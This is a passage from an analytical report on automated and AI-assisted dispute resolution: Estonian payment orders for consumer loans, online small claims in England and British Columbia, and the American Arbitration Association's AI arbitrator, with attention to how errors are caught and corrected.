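EU Law Radar, a website that follows references to the Court of Justice, argues that *OPR-Finance* already answers the first question. It also regards the 15 days as a limitation period in another form, and argues that if three years was too short, 15 days is harder to defend. But the comparison is not exact, because the borrower in *OPR-Finance* had to invoke the breach itself, whereas an Estonian borrower can object without giving a reason and the ordinary court then looks for the breach. Estonia's objection is also easier to make than the Polish and Slovak ones that the Court of Justice rejected, which had similar deadlines but required borrowers to give reasons.

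The strongest point against the procedure is that the documents don't show whether the lender assessed the borrower's creditworthiness. A borrower can at least read an unfair term in the contract, but any creditworthiness assessment is in the lender's files. Borrowers may remember that nobody asked for their bank statements, but few will know that this could save them hundreds of euros, and an even simpler objection form would not help those who don't.

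If the Court of Justice answers yes to the third question, Estonia will have to exclude consumer credit claims from the payment order procedure, and the restrictions that judges improvised in 2025 will become a legal requirement. EU Law Radar lists the case as pending, and the Court usually takes more than a year to decide such references.

How long a mistake lasts also matters. Tarvis and Volens point out that a debtor can challenge the enforcement of a court decision only on grounds that arose after the decision became final. Debtors also cannot reopen a case over something they could have raised in an objection. A borrower who misses the deadline to object may therefore have no later chance. In a second reference, described in EU Law Radar's *Case C-571/26, Kahmus*, the Supreme Court asks about borrowers who become insolvent. In insolvency proceedings, Estonian law treats a claim as uncontested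 if it rests on a final decision, even when the decision does not show that any court examined the lending. Tarvis reports that insolvency courts refuse to accept such claims, and wonders whether this is lawful. Unless the borrower objects or a court departs from the rules in this way, an error can persist from the payment order through enforcement and into insolvency without anyone having looked at the loan.

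### When an objection can catch a mistake

An objection can catch a wrong order only if the debtor receives the papers, sees a reason to object, manages to do so in time and is not put off by the possible cost. These conditions multiply. If each share counts only the debtors who met the conditions before it,

share of wrong orders caught = received × saw a reason × acted in time × accepted the cost.

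Suppose that 90% of wronged borrowers receive the papers, 20% of those see a reason to object, 80% of those could respond in time, and 70% of those accept the risk of costs. About 10% of wronged borrowers would then object (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7). These numbers are invented, but none is extreme. Perfect delivery would raise the result to only 11%, removing all fear of costs would raise it to 14%, and doubling the share who see a reason to object would raise it to 20%.

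Estonia's procedure does well on the conditions that are easiest to regulate, since people check delivery and the borrower can object without giving reasons. It does badly at ensuring that borrowers know whether they have grounds to object. Someone who borrowed 2,000 euros and stopped paying knows that the loan was real and will probably think the claim is correct. He cannot see whether the lender analysed his finances, whereas the joiner's customer in Germany could see that the table leg was loose. A borrower who objects merely to gain time gets the same check as one who knows the law, so the procedure protects some people by accident. The most honest debtors are the worst protected, because they are the least likely to contest a debt they believe they owe.

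The collectors argue for keeping claims out of the ordinary courts because a lawsuit costs the debtor around 20 times as much in fees as a payment order. If so, a borrower who objects risks having to pay those higher fees. The larger the difference, the more a sensible borrower will hesitate to object, even with a good case. Capping the costs of borrowers who object and then lose would give them less reason to hesitate, though it would not help those who see no reason to object.

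### Reform bills and an AI check before filing

The government has tried to address the problem before the objection stage. Kalamees and colleagues cite a June 2025 draft law whose explanatory memorandum considered changing the payment order rules so that lenders could not claim excessive sums from consumers and would have to respect responsible lending. In 2026 a broader government bill to speed up court proceedings reached parliament, the Riigikogu. A committee had a hearing of interest groups on the bill on its agenda for May (Riigikogu, 2026), and in early June a committee was preparing the bill's second reading (Riigikogu, *PÕSK protokoll nr 170*, 2026).

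The plan for AI is separate. Justice Minister Liisa Pakosta told ERR News that AI would screen loan applicants, and that lenders who granted improper loans should not be able to collect them. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, by justice ministry adviser Margit Lauri, describes a later check, in which AI would examine court documents for deficiencies and inconsistencies before they reach a judge and, in consumer-credit cases, check for responsible lending. In such a design, a judge still decides the case after the software prepares it or proposes an outcome.

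This check would happen even if the borrower didn't object, so it could work for people who don't know the law or fear the costs. If lenders had to file their records, there would also be records to examine. In Juha's example, a program could easily detect that 877 euros is less than 1,200, but other defects are harder to detect.

| What is wrong with the claim | Can the borrower's objection bring it out? | Can a check of the lender's documents find it? |
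|---|---|---|
| Declared income exceeds the tax records | Only if the borrower objects for some reason | Yes |
| The lender never asked about household expenses | Only if the borrower objects for some reason | Yes, if a missing record counts against the lender |
| The borrower had undisclosed loans elsewhere | Perhaps, but the borrower may prefer not to mention them | Not without data from other lenders |
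| Somebody else took out the loan in the borrower's name | Yes, if the papers arrive | Probably not |
| The borrower has already repaid part of it | Yes | Only if the lender recorded the payment |

Undisclosed loans are a large part of the problem, because some Estonians have several loans at once, or even dozens. The country has had no positive credit register, which would list everyone's current loans as well as missed payments. Reformierakond's *Maris Lauri* (2026), a notice from the governing Reform Party, reported the approval of plans for one on 10 June 2026, and Tarvis expected that it could start operating in 2028. Until then, the software will treat a borrower's statement that they have no other obligations as complete, whether or not it is true.

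The law also gives the software few fixed rules to apply. According to Tarvis, Estonia has no legal maximum for debt relative to income. The lender must be convinced that the borrower can repay, and somebody has to judge whether it had good grounds. If the ministry programs a limit, such as payments below half of income, the software may approve exactly the loans that Juha criticised. Lenders want clear, automatic criteria, but these would make the problem worse if lenders learned to produce the right documents without checking borrowers any more carefully. A badly chosen limit would also create a correlated error across every application, and borrowers might be even less inclined to challenge a loan once the court's own system had approved it.

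The AI check would catch some mistakes that the borrower's objection misses, mainly contradictions and gaps in the lender's file, but it would miss some that only the borrower can report. That is an argument for having both, and for including the software's result in the papers sent to the borrower. For example, if those papers stated that the lender had supplied no record of household expenses, the borrower would have a reason to object, which the present documents don't provide.

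The check would still depend on lenders to submit truthful records. A justice ministry regulation of October 2025, Justiits- ja Digiministeerium's *Justiitsministri 5. augusti 2015. a määruse nr 26 „Maksekäsu kiirmenetluse infosüsteemi asutamine* (2025), lets the system's operator block a company from filing through an automatic data connection for three years if the company submits false or incomplete data. For a company with thousands of claims, losing that connection would probably hurt more than losing a single case. But the operator has to discover the false data first, and when a lender has understated someone's household expenses, often only the borrower will know.

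## Online small claims in England and British Columbia

England and the Canadian province of British Columbia both let people bring small claims online without a lawyer. Software helps them write the claim, carries messages between the two sides and tracks deadlines, but a judge or tribunal member still decides every contested case. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls headed civil justice in England and Wales, expects people to accept machine decisions in small disputes, provided they can appeal to a human judge. For five years, a party in British Columbia could cancel a small claims decision and start again in court, which offers some evidence of how much such an appeal would achieve.

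### From the form to the decision

In 2016 the English judge Lord Briggs reviewed the civil courts and concluded that they served people with small claims badly. Lawyers cost too much for the sums involved, and the loser might also have to pay the other side's lawyer. Briggs proposed an online court whose software would help people turn a grievance into a claim that the court and the opponent could understand. The county court first piloted online money claims in August 2017, according to his speech *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026).

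Suppose the joiner and his customer both lived in Leeds. The online service asks the joiner who owes him money, how much and why, and turns his answers into a claim. The customer can reply online that he owes the money, that he owes part of it and wants to pay in instalments, or that he owes nothing. If the customer disputes the claim, the two usually have to try a free telephone mediation session. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil courts* (2025), a judge assigns defended claims to one of four tracks. The simplest, the small claims track, normally takes money claims of up to £10,000.

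In British Columbia, claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars go to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which is independent of the courts and works almost entirely online. The joiner would start with the tribunal's Solution Explorer, a free questionnaire that provides legal information, template letters and the right application form. If the customer responds, the two can negotiate on a private platform. A case manager then tries to help them agree, and if that fails, a tribunal member decides, usually from written evidence and arguments. The decision can be enforced like a court order.

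| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the claim | Asks questions and fills in the form | Senior members of the BC tribunal approve its legal information |
| Sorting claims | Classifies the dispute (BC) | BC staff check whether the tribunal may hear it; English judges choose the track |
| Offers to settle | Carries offers between the parties | The parties decide, with help from a mediator or case manager |
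| No reply | Keeps track of the deadline | The claimant asks for a default judgment |
| Contested decision | Collects the evidence and arguments | A judge or tribunal member decides |

Software therefore does a lot of preparation but decides very little, though some of that preparation may end a dispute. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) records 35,146 Solution Explorer sessions that year, only a quarter of which led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people settled matters themselves. Others may have given up, perhaps because the questionnaire gave them the impression that they had no case. If that impression was wrong, nobody will review the mistake, because there is no decision to appeal.

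### Defendants who never reply

Between April and June 2026, the county courts of England and Wales received 571,250 new claims and gave 368,000 judgments, 94% of them by default, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). The Law Gazette (2026) reported that defendants contested 82,000 claims in the same quarter and that 12,000 went to trial, or about one trial for every 29 default judgments. The totals include claims that large creditors file in bulk, so they don't describe the online service alone. Many of the judgments also concern claims from earlier months.

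In British Columbia the tribunal closed 4,715 small claims in the year to March 2025. Claimants withdrew or the parties settled 47% of them, a tribunal member decided 23% on the merits, and 22% ended because a party failed to respond or broke the rules. The tribunal refused the rest. The 22% is a share of all closed cases, while England's 94% is a share of judgments. Among cases that ended in a default or merits decision, British Columbia's default share is 49%. The remaining difference may come largely from the bulk creditors.

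The Civil Resolution Tribunal has worked on getting more people to respond, and its default share for small claims, which was 39% in 2018/19, later fell. That progress may not have lasted, since the tribunal recorded 190 defaults among 548 closed small claims (35%) in one month of 2026.

An English court enters a default judgment for a fixed sum with hardly any human involvement and without examining whether the defendant owes it. In British Columbia a tribunal member decides, but generally assumes that a party who does not respond is liable, so the claim is not tested there either. Involving a person therefore helps only if that person has something to examine and is responsible for examining it.

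A defendant who learns of a judgment later can ask the court to set it aside. English courts must do this if the judgment was entered too early. Otherwise the defendant must act promptly and show a real prospect of defending the claim or some other good reason. A claimant may validly send the papers to the defendant's last known address, so somebody who has moved house can be bound by a judgment without having seen the claim. Applying usually costs about £300, though people on low incomes can get help with the fee. Credit Connect's *County Court judgment volumes hit highest levels since 2019* (2026) gives a median judgment of close to £500 across the UK and Ireland. The fee alone is more than half of that, so a defendant with a good defence may still find it cheaper to pay the debt.

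In British Columbia, tribunal members decided 83 requests to cancel a default or similar decision in 2024/25, across all types of claim. They approved 73, usually because the respondent had never received the notice. The approved requests amount to about 7% of the 1,097 default and similar decisions made that year. That figure excludes respondents who still have not heard of the claim and those who heard but were too discouraged to ask for a cancellation.

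### Starting again in court

Until 2022 a party who disagreed with a final small claims decision in British Columbia could file a notice of objection within 28 days. The notice cancelled the decision and let both sides start over in the Provincial Court, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Changes to the Notice of Objection Process* (2022) explains. The Provincial Court of British Columbia (2017) told parties that the judge would learn of the tribunal's decision only at the end of the trial. If the objector did worse in court than at the tribunal, the judge could impose a penalty of up to 20% of the tribunal's order, or up to 600 dollars on an order for 3,000 dollars.

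The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2022 2023* (2023) counts a total of 666 notices of objection, or 14% of final small claims decisions. The share was 17% up to March 2020, then 14% and 12% in the next two years. The 6% figure for 2022/23 means little because most of that year's decisions came after the right to object had ended.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2019 2020* (2020) reports 132 notices of objection for that year, which was 15% of final decisions but only 2.6% of all completed small claims. The tribunal emphasised the lower figure as a sign that it was relieving the courts. That figure suits that purpose, but it is a poor measure of whether parties accepted the outcomes. About half of the completed cases had ended in a settlement, a withdrawal or a refusal to hear the claim. Another third were defaults, and since January 2019 a party in default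 could no longer object.

The annual reports don't record what the Provincial Court decided in these cases. Many may never have reached a judge, since an objection cancelled the decision and somebody then had to pursue the claim in court. A claimant whose 400-dollar award was cancelled might well have dropped the matter. As in Germany, an objection could end a case without anyone finding out who was right. The court's decisions would have shown how often two human decision-makers disagree about a small claim, at least in this self-selected group, because a judge who hears a case afresh without knowing the first result gives an independent second opinion.

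The *Attorney General Statutes Amendment Act, 2022* (Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, 2022) abolished the right of appeal for small claims decisions from 1 July 2022 and contains no reason for the change. The Civil Resolution Tribunal (2022) noted that these decisions would now be challenged in the same way as its other decisions, through judicial review by the province's Supreme Court. In *B.C. proposes amendments to small claims, child support legislation* (Burns, 2022), the lawyer Scott Stanley said the change "probably makes good sense" because the old appeal was essentially a new trial, though he would have preferred an ordinary appeal. Deciding a dispute over a few hundred dollars twice from scratch is expensive, which was probably part of the motive.

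In judicial review, the court decides whether the tribunal acted fairly and reasonably, and doesn't hear the dispute again. In a 2024 case, a homeowner complained that a contractor had repaired his ceiling badly. Both sides had expert reports, but the homeowner had refused to let the contractor's expert into the house. The tribunal relied on the homeowner's expert and ordered the contractor to pay 3,000 dollars. The Supreme Court dismissed the contractor's challenge, partly because he had never asked the tribunal to order an inspection, and found the tribunal's view of the evidence not unreasonable. The court did not decide whether the ceiling was badly repaired, which the contractor could have disputed again in a fresh hearing.

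In 2024/25, parties filed 18 applications for judicial review of small claims decisions, equal to 1.7% of the 1,081 final decisions. In 2020/21, they had objected to 14% of decisions. Objecting was easy, while judicial review is harder and offers parties less, so the drop is not evidence that the tribunal became more accurate.

### Vos's prediction and Briggs's reply

Vos told an audience at the Supreme Court of New South Wales in 2026 that people would probably come to accept "machine-enabled resolution of small disputes at first instance" for economic reasons. According to Legal Futures' *Vos*, an article on the lecture, he expected change to be slow at first and then to speed up. He also wanted people to keep a right to a human decision unless they had freely agreed to a machine. That condition is hard to meet in small claims, because the defendant did not choose to be there and often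 doesn't answer, and silence could hardly count as informed consent.

Vos made the fuller argument in an earlier lecture, reported in Legal Futures' *Vos*. He said that parties to small claims often want a quick, free result "without much caring whether the outcome is robust and dependable". He thought the public would trust AI decisions if people understood which decisions a machine had made and could ultimately question them before a human judge. The proposal thus depends on parties wanting speed, machines being reliable enough, and appeals correcting the machines' mistakes.

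In a speech in May 2026, Briggs accepts much of this. He guesses that the average taxpayer would be happy to let a robot decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle bought on eBay, but doubts that people would accept a robot's decision when their liberty, home, access to their children or financial survival was at risk. He calls the choice a "democratic question" that the public has to settle because it pays for the courts, and he doesn't think judges should decide whether robots replace them. He says his guess dates from discussions during the 2016 review, so it is not strong evidence of what people want now.

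Briggs divides cases by their consequences, while court rules mostly divide them by the amount of money involved. But even a small judgment can have lasting consequences, because an English county court judgment normally stays on a public register for six years unless the debtor pays within a month. Briggs says the threshold is hard to define and may shift.

Briggs is, if anything, more emphatic than Vos about the economics. AI can draft a claim in seconds for someone who could never have afforded a lawyer, but court staff and judges need far longer to read it. He expects a "tsunami" of small and medium claims. The civil courts' annual surplus of about £100 million vanished in the pandemic. He thinks taxpayers are unlikely to fund many more judges, and that raising court fees would be the wrong way to limit claims. Courts will therefore have to use AI themselves, and he doubts that help with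 summaries and spelling will save enough time.

Claims have risen fast. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) counted 454,000 county court claims for the last quarter of 2025, and the figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 26% higher. It is unclear how much of this rise is due to AI, since bulk creditors also file more claims when more people fall behind on bills. Defended claims grew more slowly, by 15% on the year, and the number of trials fell by 10%.

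### Whether parties mainly want speed

A small claim in England currently takes a median of 41 weeks to reach trial. *What a difference a year makes* (Vos, 2025) compares the couple of minutes an AI would need to assess damages for an injury with a wait of perhaps two years for a hearing. A faster decision would remove only part of the delay, because the defendant still needs time to reply and both sides have to collect evidence.

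The British Columbia tribunal surveyed participants throughout a period when its cases began to take much longer but its way of deciding them stayed broadly the same. This created a rough, unplanned test of what people value.

| All types of claim | 2020/21 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to resolution | 86 days | 277 days |
| Felt the tribunal handled the dispute in a timely manner | 80% | 51% |
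| Felt the tribunal treated them fairly | 82% | 80% |
| Would recommend the tribunal to others | 80% | 75% |

Cases took more than three times as long and people noticed, but most respondents would still recommend the tribunal. They liked, among other things, fair decisions based on facts and the chance to explain their side. If speed mattered most to them, the share who would recommend the tribunal (bottom row) would probably have fallen much further. But this evidence is weak, because in 2024/25 only 4% of those invited completed the survey, 71% of respondents were applicants, and some had not yet received a decision.

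The old objections in British Columbia also count against Vos on this point. After about one final decision in seven, a party objected, which meant giving up a finished case for a new one in court and risking a penalty. Some no doubt wanted delay, but people who have just lost a case they think they should have won do care whether the outcome is dependable, even when the sum is small.

Vos's description probably fits claimants with a good case fairly well. The joiner wants his 600 euros soon, and any delay hurts him. But the customer with the loose table leg, who has to pay, would rather wait for the right decision than get a wrong one quickly.

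### Whether machines are reliable enough

In both systems, people decide the contested cases, so neither provides evidence of how well a machine would decide a disputed fact, such as who damaged a table. Years of experience with the online forms and negotiation platforms do show that the public can use them.

Deciding a case well requires noticing when the file is incomplete and judging whether finding out more is worth the effort, as two British Columbia court rulings illustrate. In a dispute between an apartment owner and the building's owners' corporation, the owner's first response indicated that it had made all the alterations at issue, but the rest of the file suggested that a previous owner had made some of them. The province's Supreme Court set the tribunal's decision aside in 2024, partly because the tribunal should have asked about the discrepancy. It also found that the tribunal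 had not thought enough about whether it needed an oral hearing, even though neither party had requested one. In the ceiling case, by contrast, the same court held that the tribunal had no duty to order an inspection unprompted. An AI model may give a well-reasoned answer based on the file and still fail to notice that the file is incomplete.

Vos's reservations go beyond accuracy. In the 2025 speech he argued that machines may never fully reproduce human emotion and insight, and that a law developed by machines might stop absorbing new human thinking, particularly if people lost the ability to check the results. Briggs thinks judges are better than robots at equity and mercy. He thinks they are also better at reasoning, but that this may change. These objections carry less weight in a small claim, such as a dispute over a kettle. Hardly anyone expects a small claims judge to develop the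 law, and most defendants in such cases would probably prefer a correct decision to a merciful one.

Briggs also doubts that having a judge approve the AI's draft would solve the problem. He asks whether the litigant has really had a human judge if the judge only reviews, and how judges would keep up their skills.

A court could measure a model's reliability directly by having it decide pending cases from their files, without showing anyone the results, while a judge decides them as usual. A second judge could also decide some of the cases, to measure how often judges disagree with each other. If two judges reach different results in 15% of cases, a model that differs from the first judge in 15% may be no less reliable than a second judge.

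### What appeals would correct

Under Vos's proposal, the losing party would usually have to bring the appeal, and would first have to find the fault in a machine's reasons. In England, a small claims appeal normally needs permission, and the higher judge reviews the decision without rehearing the whole case. Such a review is better at correcting errors of law than misjudgments of witnesses. In 2025, Vos cited the limits of appeal as a reason for caution, because a decision that is still wrong after an appeal will usually stay wrong.

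The reversal rate, meaning the share of appealed decisions that a higher authority reverses, depends on who appeals as well as on how many decisions are wrong. People often use this rate to judge a decision-maker. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes, generously, that the appeal judge is always right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 300 |
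| Wrong decisions appealed | 20 | 30 |
| Correct decisions appealed | 20 | 90 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 25% |
| Error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Standing errors after appeal | 30 | 270 |

System B has half the reversal rate of System A but makes six times as many errors. Parties who lose in System B appeal for poor reasons or can't tell a wrong decision from a right one, so many of their appeals are against correct decisions. Machine decisions could easily produce this pattern if their reasons read well whether or not the decisions are correct.

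Requests to cancel default and non-compliance decisions in British Columbia show a similar pattern. The figures in this table come from the tribunal's annual reports and cover all types of claim.

| Year to March | Such decisions | Requests decided | Requests approved | Share of requests approved | Share of decisions cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,764 | 121 | 38 | 31% | 2% |
| 2021 | 1,116 | 129 | 48 | 37% | 4% |
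| 2022 | 1,046 | 118 | 72 | 61% | 7% |
| 2023 | 874 | 67 | 51 | 76% | 6% |
| 2024 | 1,144 | 56 | 47 | 84% | 4% |
| 2025 | 1,097 | 83 | 73 | 88% | 7% |

The success rate nearly tripled in five years, but the share of default decisions that the tribunal cancelled stayed between 2% and 7%. The higher success rate does not by itself show that the defaults became much worse. Fewer people with weak grounds may have applied, or tribunal members may have become more generous. The last column is approximate because some requests concern defaults from the year before.

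Without assumptions about the people who did not appeal, the figures put only very wide limits on the error rate:

reversed ÷ all decisions ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − (upheld ÷ all decisions).

If each cancellation counts as an error, the range for the 2025 row is 7% to 99%. The true figure is surely nearer 7%, since most debtors who don't respond probably owe the money, but the table contains no evidence of this.

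Even a reversal doesn't always prove that the first decision was a mistake. In another British Columbia case, neighbours fought over an inflatable hot tub on a rooftop balcony, where the building's bylaw allowed only certain items, including patio furniture. The tribunal found that the tub was patio furniture, and a Supreme Court judge upheld the decision. The Court of Appeal reversed it in 2024, holding that the tub was not patio furniture.

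Vos's safeguard would work best if appealing were as easy as objecting used to be in British Columbia, but judges would need time to hear the appeals. Suppose machines decided the 12,000 claims that now go to trial in England and Wales each quarter, and losers demanded a fresh hearing at British Columbia's old rate of 14%. Judges would rehear about 1,700 cases instead of trying 12,000. But many defended claims settle today because a trial is slow and unpleasant. If the offer of a free decision within minutes stopped people from settling, machines would decide all 82,000 defended claims, and the same 14% rate would produce about 11,500 hearings, nearly as many as judges hold now. The rate might also rise, since AI can write appeals in seconds, as it can claims.

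## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Software now writes the first draft of some decisions at the American Arbitration Association (AAA), whereas judges in England and tribunal members in British Columbia write their own. The AAA is a non-profit that organises arbitration, in which two sides agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, normally binds both sides, and courts will enforce it. On 3 November 2025 the AAA opened its "AI arbitrator" to construction disputes between two parties who agree to do without a hearing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool from a major arbitration institution that generates awards. The AI proposes an award, which takes effect only if a human arbitrator signs it.

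### From filing to award

Suppose the joiner now works in Ohio and has fitted staircases for a building contractor, who withholds the last $30,000 because the work was late. Under the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the joiner files online and pays $2,500, which covers administration and the human arbitrator's pay. That fee is too high for recovering 600 euros for a table, so the stakes here are low only by the standards of the building trade. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If he refuses, the joiner gets the fee back, and the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator if their contract provides for AAA arbitration.

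If the contractor agrees, the two sides upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities in up to four rounds of ten business days each. The AI summarises each submission, then writes an account of the whole case with a timeline and the key issues, and both sides can comment. It also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The AAA replaces that person if a party objects on grounds such as bias.

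The parties don't see the remaining steps. According to the AAA's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the AI first summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis. Finally, it drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments.

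The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. It trained the AI on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*. Past awards are useful for teaching the AI how construction arbitrators reason, but they are weaker evidence of the right answer because hardly any will have been reviewed on the merits. If arbitrators have habitually awarded too little for delay, the AI may have learned to do the same, and an arbitrator from the same profession would probably not notice the error in its draft.

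### Misread submissions and misread contracts

The AAA's launch notice, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), describes the parties as the first level of human oversight. They are well suited to catching misreadings. If the AI's summary says a joiner finished on 3 May when he finished on 3 March, he will notice at once without knowing any law, because he was there and has $30,000 depending on the date.

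Suppose the dates are right, but the draft award applies the contract's delay clause to three weeks of delay that the contractor caused. The joiner never sees the draft, so he learns of the mistake only when he reads the signed award. By then the arbitrator is allowed to correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

| Mistake | Can the parties catch it in the summaries? | Can the arbitrator catch it in the draft? | Can anyone correct it after the award? |
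|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong completion date | Yes | Only by going back to the documents | Only if it is a clerical slip |
| Overlooked exhibit | Yes, if they compare the summary with what they filed | Only by going back to the documents | Hardly ever |
| Delay clause misread | No | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Precedent that doesn't exist | Only if it is already in a summary | Yes, by looking it up | Doubtful |
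| Damages added up wrongly | No | Yes | Yes, on a request within ten business days |

The last column looks bleak because American courts review awards narrowly. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026) that courts can set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, misbehaved or was biased, but generally can't examine the reasoning. He doubts that one invented citation would be enough to set one aside.

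The restriction to documents is supposed to keep the hardest questions away from the AI, but it doesn't remove questions of credibility. If the joiner writes that the site wasn't ready and the contractor writes that it was, somebody still has to decide whom to believe. *The AI Arbitrator: A Worthwhile Experiment* (2026), a post on the AAA's website, therefore goes too far when it argues that without live witnesses there is no concern about AI judging credibility. The better argument for the restriction is that a human arbitrator who works from paper can't watch the witnesses either, so the AI is at less of a disadvantage than it would be at a hearing.

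Both checks also depend on the software showing people the right material. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 list several faults that the AAA had fixed. Arbitrators could move on to the amounts before giving the required feedback on the key issues, the system could use its analysis of an issue before that analysis was complete, and the AI assistant could return the same answer about different documents. In one of the faults still open, a page of case highlights sometimes wrongly indicated that the claimant had filed no position statement. An arbitrator who trusted that page could have decided a case without reading one side's argument. The AAA asks users who see this fault to contact it so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything.

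### Savings without published results

The AAA says on its product page that the AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45% and time by 20 to 25%, and attributes these figures to "early results". The figures can't have come from finished cases. The AAA published nearly the same ones in October 2025, before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, where it attributed them to "early testing". The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not produced an award as of March 2026, and attributes this partly to the need for both sides to agree.

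The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a cut of 40 to 50%, about twice the reduction promised on the product page. The deadlines in the rules suggest that achieving either reduction depends mostly on the parties. Ten business days for the contractor's response, three rounds of submissions and five days for the award add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting time for comments on the summaries. A counterclaim can add two more weeks. Since July, due dates have moved up when a party finishes a stage early, so a case can go faster if both sides hurry. But the AI can't make them hurry, and a contractor who is holding $30,000 has little reason to finish early.

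The AAA now accepts commercial as well as construction cases for its AI arbitrator, though only if they are money claims. It doesn't offer binding AI-led arbitration in California, where legislators have been considering limits on delegation to AI. On its product page, the AAA applies the savings figures to both kinds of case, although the early results come from construction disputes.

Nobody outside the AAA can say how well the system has done. The product page lists six industry prizes and nominations, but doesn't give the number of awards arbitrators have signed, the system's accuracy rate or the share of drafts arbitrators changed. The July release notes list a fault that sends parties duplicate emails after a final award. Some cases may have reached a final award by then, or the fault may have turned up in testing. In a video notice, *AI Arbitrator: Guardrails and Oversight*, the AAA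 says that it evaluates the system for reliability and bias, but gives no results.

A revision rate would help, but like the reversal rate on appeal, it includes only the mistakes that someone finds. A rate of 5% could mean that 5% of drafts were wrong and arbitrators corrected them all, or that 20% were wrong and arbitrators corrected a quarter of them, leaving errors in 15% of awards. To tell which is true, the AAA would need a second arbitrator to decide some of the same cases without seeing the draft.

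Non-binding awards are a convenient place for the American Arbitration Association to start with its AI arbitrator. The rules let parties choose such an award, which neither side can cite as evidence in other proceedings or, unless both agree, enter as a judgment. If the arbitrator makes a mistake, the parties lose their fee and some time.

### How much the signature is worth

One strength of the design is that both sides know from the start that they are dealing with AI and know the name of the person who answers for the award. Under the October 2025 answers, that person is responsible for finding and correcting any deficiency before signing. Disclosure also helps protect the award from challenge. Akin's *International Arbitration*, a law firm's note on the system, warns that a losing party might accuse a tribunal of exceeding its powers by using AI. That complaint is much harder to sustain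 here, where the party has expressly consented to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, than in the cases where an arbitrator used AI without telling anyone.

The AAA describes the AI's role inconsistently. Its rules use the term "preliminary decision", but its product page says the AI makes no case decisions. The first version of the consent clause, in the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), had the human arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the decision. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed". The other rules give the arbitrator full power to rewrite the draft, so the addition may only have clarified this, but "validating" suggests an arbitrator who expects to agree with the draft.

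The main worry is that arbitrators will sign the AI's drafts without properly reviewing them. In the post on the AAA's website, the author acknowledges that "cynics" expect a rubber stamp, but prefers to believe arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they are part of an important experiment. The first few may be, but such vigilance tends to wear off once the work becomes routine. The experiments on people who review AI drafts are a better guide to how arbitrators will behave than the author's hope.

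The economics also encourage the arbitrator to rely on the AI. Suppose $1,500 of the $2,500 fee reaches an arbitrator who normally charges $400 an hour (both the share and the rate are invented). That pays for less than four hours on the whole case, including the comments on the issues and the analysis. An arbitrator who read every exhibit before opening the draft would find more mistakes, but would also use up most of the savings that the AAA advertises. The savings come from relying on the AI, but the more the arbitrator has to rely on it, the less safe the system is.

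If an arbitrator did sign without reading, the losing party would struggle to prove it. Under the rules, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify, and neither the arbitrator nor the AAA is liable for mistakes. Judges have similar protection, but their decisions can be appealed.

The AAA could close part of the gap by showing both sides the draft before the arbitrator signs. The joiner has more reason than anyone else involved to look for the misread delay clause, and he would spot it immediately. This would add another round of argument, since the losing side would object to everything. But the arbitrator would have a list of alleged mistakes to check instead of a finished text with no obvious errors.

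### Consent before and after the dispute

Sir Geoffrey Vos wants litigants to keep a right to a human judge, but he is less concerned about AI in arbitration. In *AI in Arbitration*, Vos (2026) argues that parties who can choose the law and the forum for their dispute can also choose a machine to decide it. A court would impose the machine on people who might justly claim a constitutional right to a human judge. He thinks the bigger question is what happens when an AI process goes wrong, "as it surely will".

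Consent is strongest when the parties give it after the dispute has arisen. The joiner and the contractor then know what they are fighting about, whether the documents will settle it and how much they could lose. Either can refuse and lose only the chance of a cheaper award, so refusal gives each side a way to escalate the case without giving a reason. But a party who expects to lose, or is in no rush to pay, will often refuse, which may be one reason the first award took so long.

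Still, a company that opts in accepts the risk of a wrong award, and it can't judge the size of that risk while the AAA publishes no error rate. Some parties also opt in without a lawyer. Smaller companies and people representing themselves account for nearly 40% of the AAA's commercial and construction cases, according to the AAA's *Faster. Better. Smarter*. The filing form's default settings matter for them. Until the July update, the form preselected a binding award, so a claimant who clicked through it would have requested one without thinking about it. The form now requires users to make that choice themselves.

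Parties can also agree to the AI arbitrator in advance. A small joinery firm that signs a large contractor's standard subcontract might accept such a clause months before anything goes wrong, without anyone having discussed it. Vos finds it easy to imagine these clauses becoming widespread.

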